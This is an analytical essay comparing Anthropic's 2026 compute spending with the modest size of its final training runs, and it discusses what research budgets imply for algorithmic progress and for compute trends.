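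Anthropic has published enough about its finances to compare its spending with the size of its training runs. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). More than half of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to running models for users.

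Yet the final training runs were fairly small. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). That total includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post that cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

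At Grok 4's price per operation, 1e26 FLOP would cost $100 million. That is about 2% of the $4.5 billion or more that Anthropic spent on compute for research and development in those six months. Even ten such runs would have taken less than a quarter of that spending. The rest must have gone to other uses, such as experiments, failed runs and larger, unreleased models.

The gap between Anthropic's spending and the compute used in its final training runs has probably widened. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was spending about 90 times as much per year as in 2023, and each dollar bought roughly 2.5 times as much compute if prices followed their usual trend. If final runs had kept a constant share of that spending, their compute would have grown about 230-fold. A run of 1e26 FLOP in 2026 would then mean a run of only about 4e23 FLOP in 2023, barely more than GPT-3 used in 2020. That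 is hard to believe, because in 2023 Anthropic was already selling models that competed with GPT-4.

Growth in spending somewhat overstates growth in compute. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's filing, says that the third-quarter bill included $5 billion for short-term computing, at much higher prices than under long-term contracts. But even if half the bill had bought no compute, the 2023 run would still be estimated at less than 1e24 FLOP.

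Kaplan's statement also covers most of the year's models, but not all. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models could have used more compute, and assumed 3e26 FLOP for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. A final run of that size would cost about $300 million, still a small part of research spending.

McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement had come from algorithms, not just more compute, but that compute remained an important foundation for research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. Anthropic had filed to sell shares that autumn, so it had a reason to present itself as efficient.

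### Budgets that buy better algorithms

Better algorithms cost money too, because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45.

By this formula, a company that quadruples its research compute but keeps the same staff makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that this share falls below half once the growth in research compute is counted separately. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this formula.

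If this is right, the size of the final run understates what a large budget contributes. A company can spend billions on experiments and use the results to train a better model with less compute. The chart of training compute would show a smaller run, even though the company had spent more on making the model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration in the company's AI research. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score on its internal capability index to more compute and organisational investment. This fits the budget hypothesis better than Anthropic's account does, but "more compute" could mean a larger final run, more experiments or both. Anthropic was also buying far more compute, so the two accounts differ mainly on how much of the improvement came from algorithms.

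In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. The company still has to earn or raise that money, and it has warned investors that its revenue must grow significantly to meet these obligations.

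### How far this evidence reaches back to 2015

The runs of 2025 and 2026 are a poor guide to whether cost was an obstacle ten years earlier. Very few organisations can pay $500 million for one model, so universities are unsurprisingly missing from the top of the list, but far more organisations could have paid for the original AlphaGo.

The obstacles other than money have also changed. Around 2015, developers were still learning how to use hundreds of chips on one project, while in 2025 OpenAI knew how to use far more chips than it could spare. Companies also disclose much less now. About half of the notable models on Epoch AI's list have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models, so the largest run of 2026 may not be on the list.

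The later evidence is more useful for judging whether a jump in compute requires a jump in a company's total budget. When final runs take only a small share of that budget, a company can make one ten times larger by moving funds from other work. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5e27 FLOP, at least 15 times as much as most of its 2026 models used. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, the run would cost $1.5 billion, less than a sixth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter alone. The compute chart would show a sharp break for Anthropic even if its total spending had stayed on trend.
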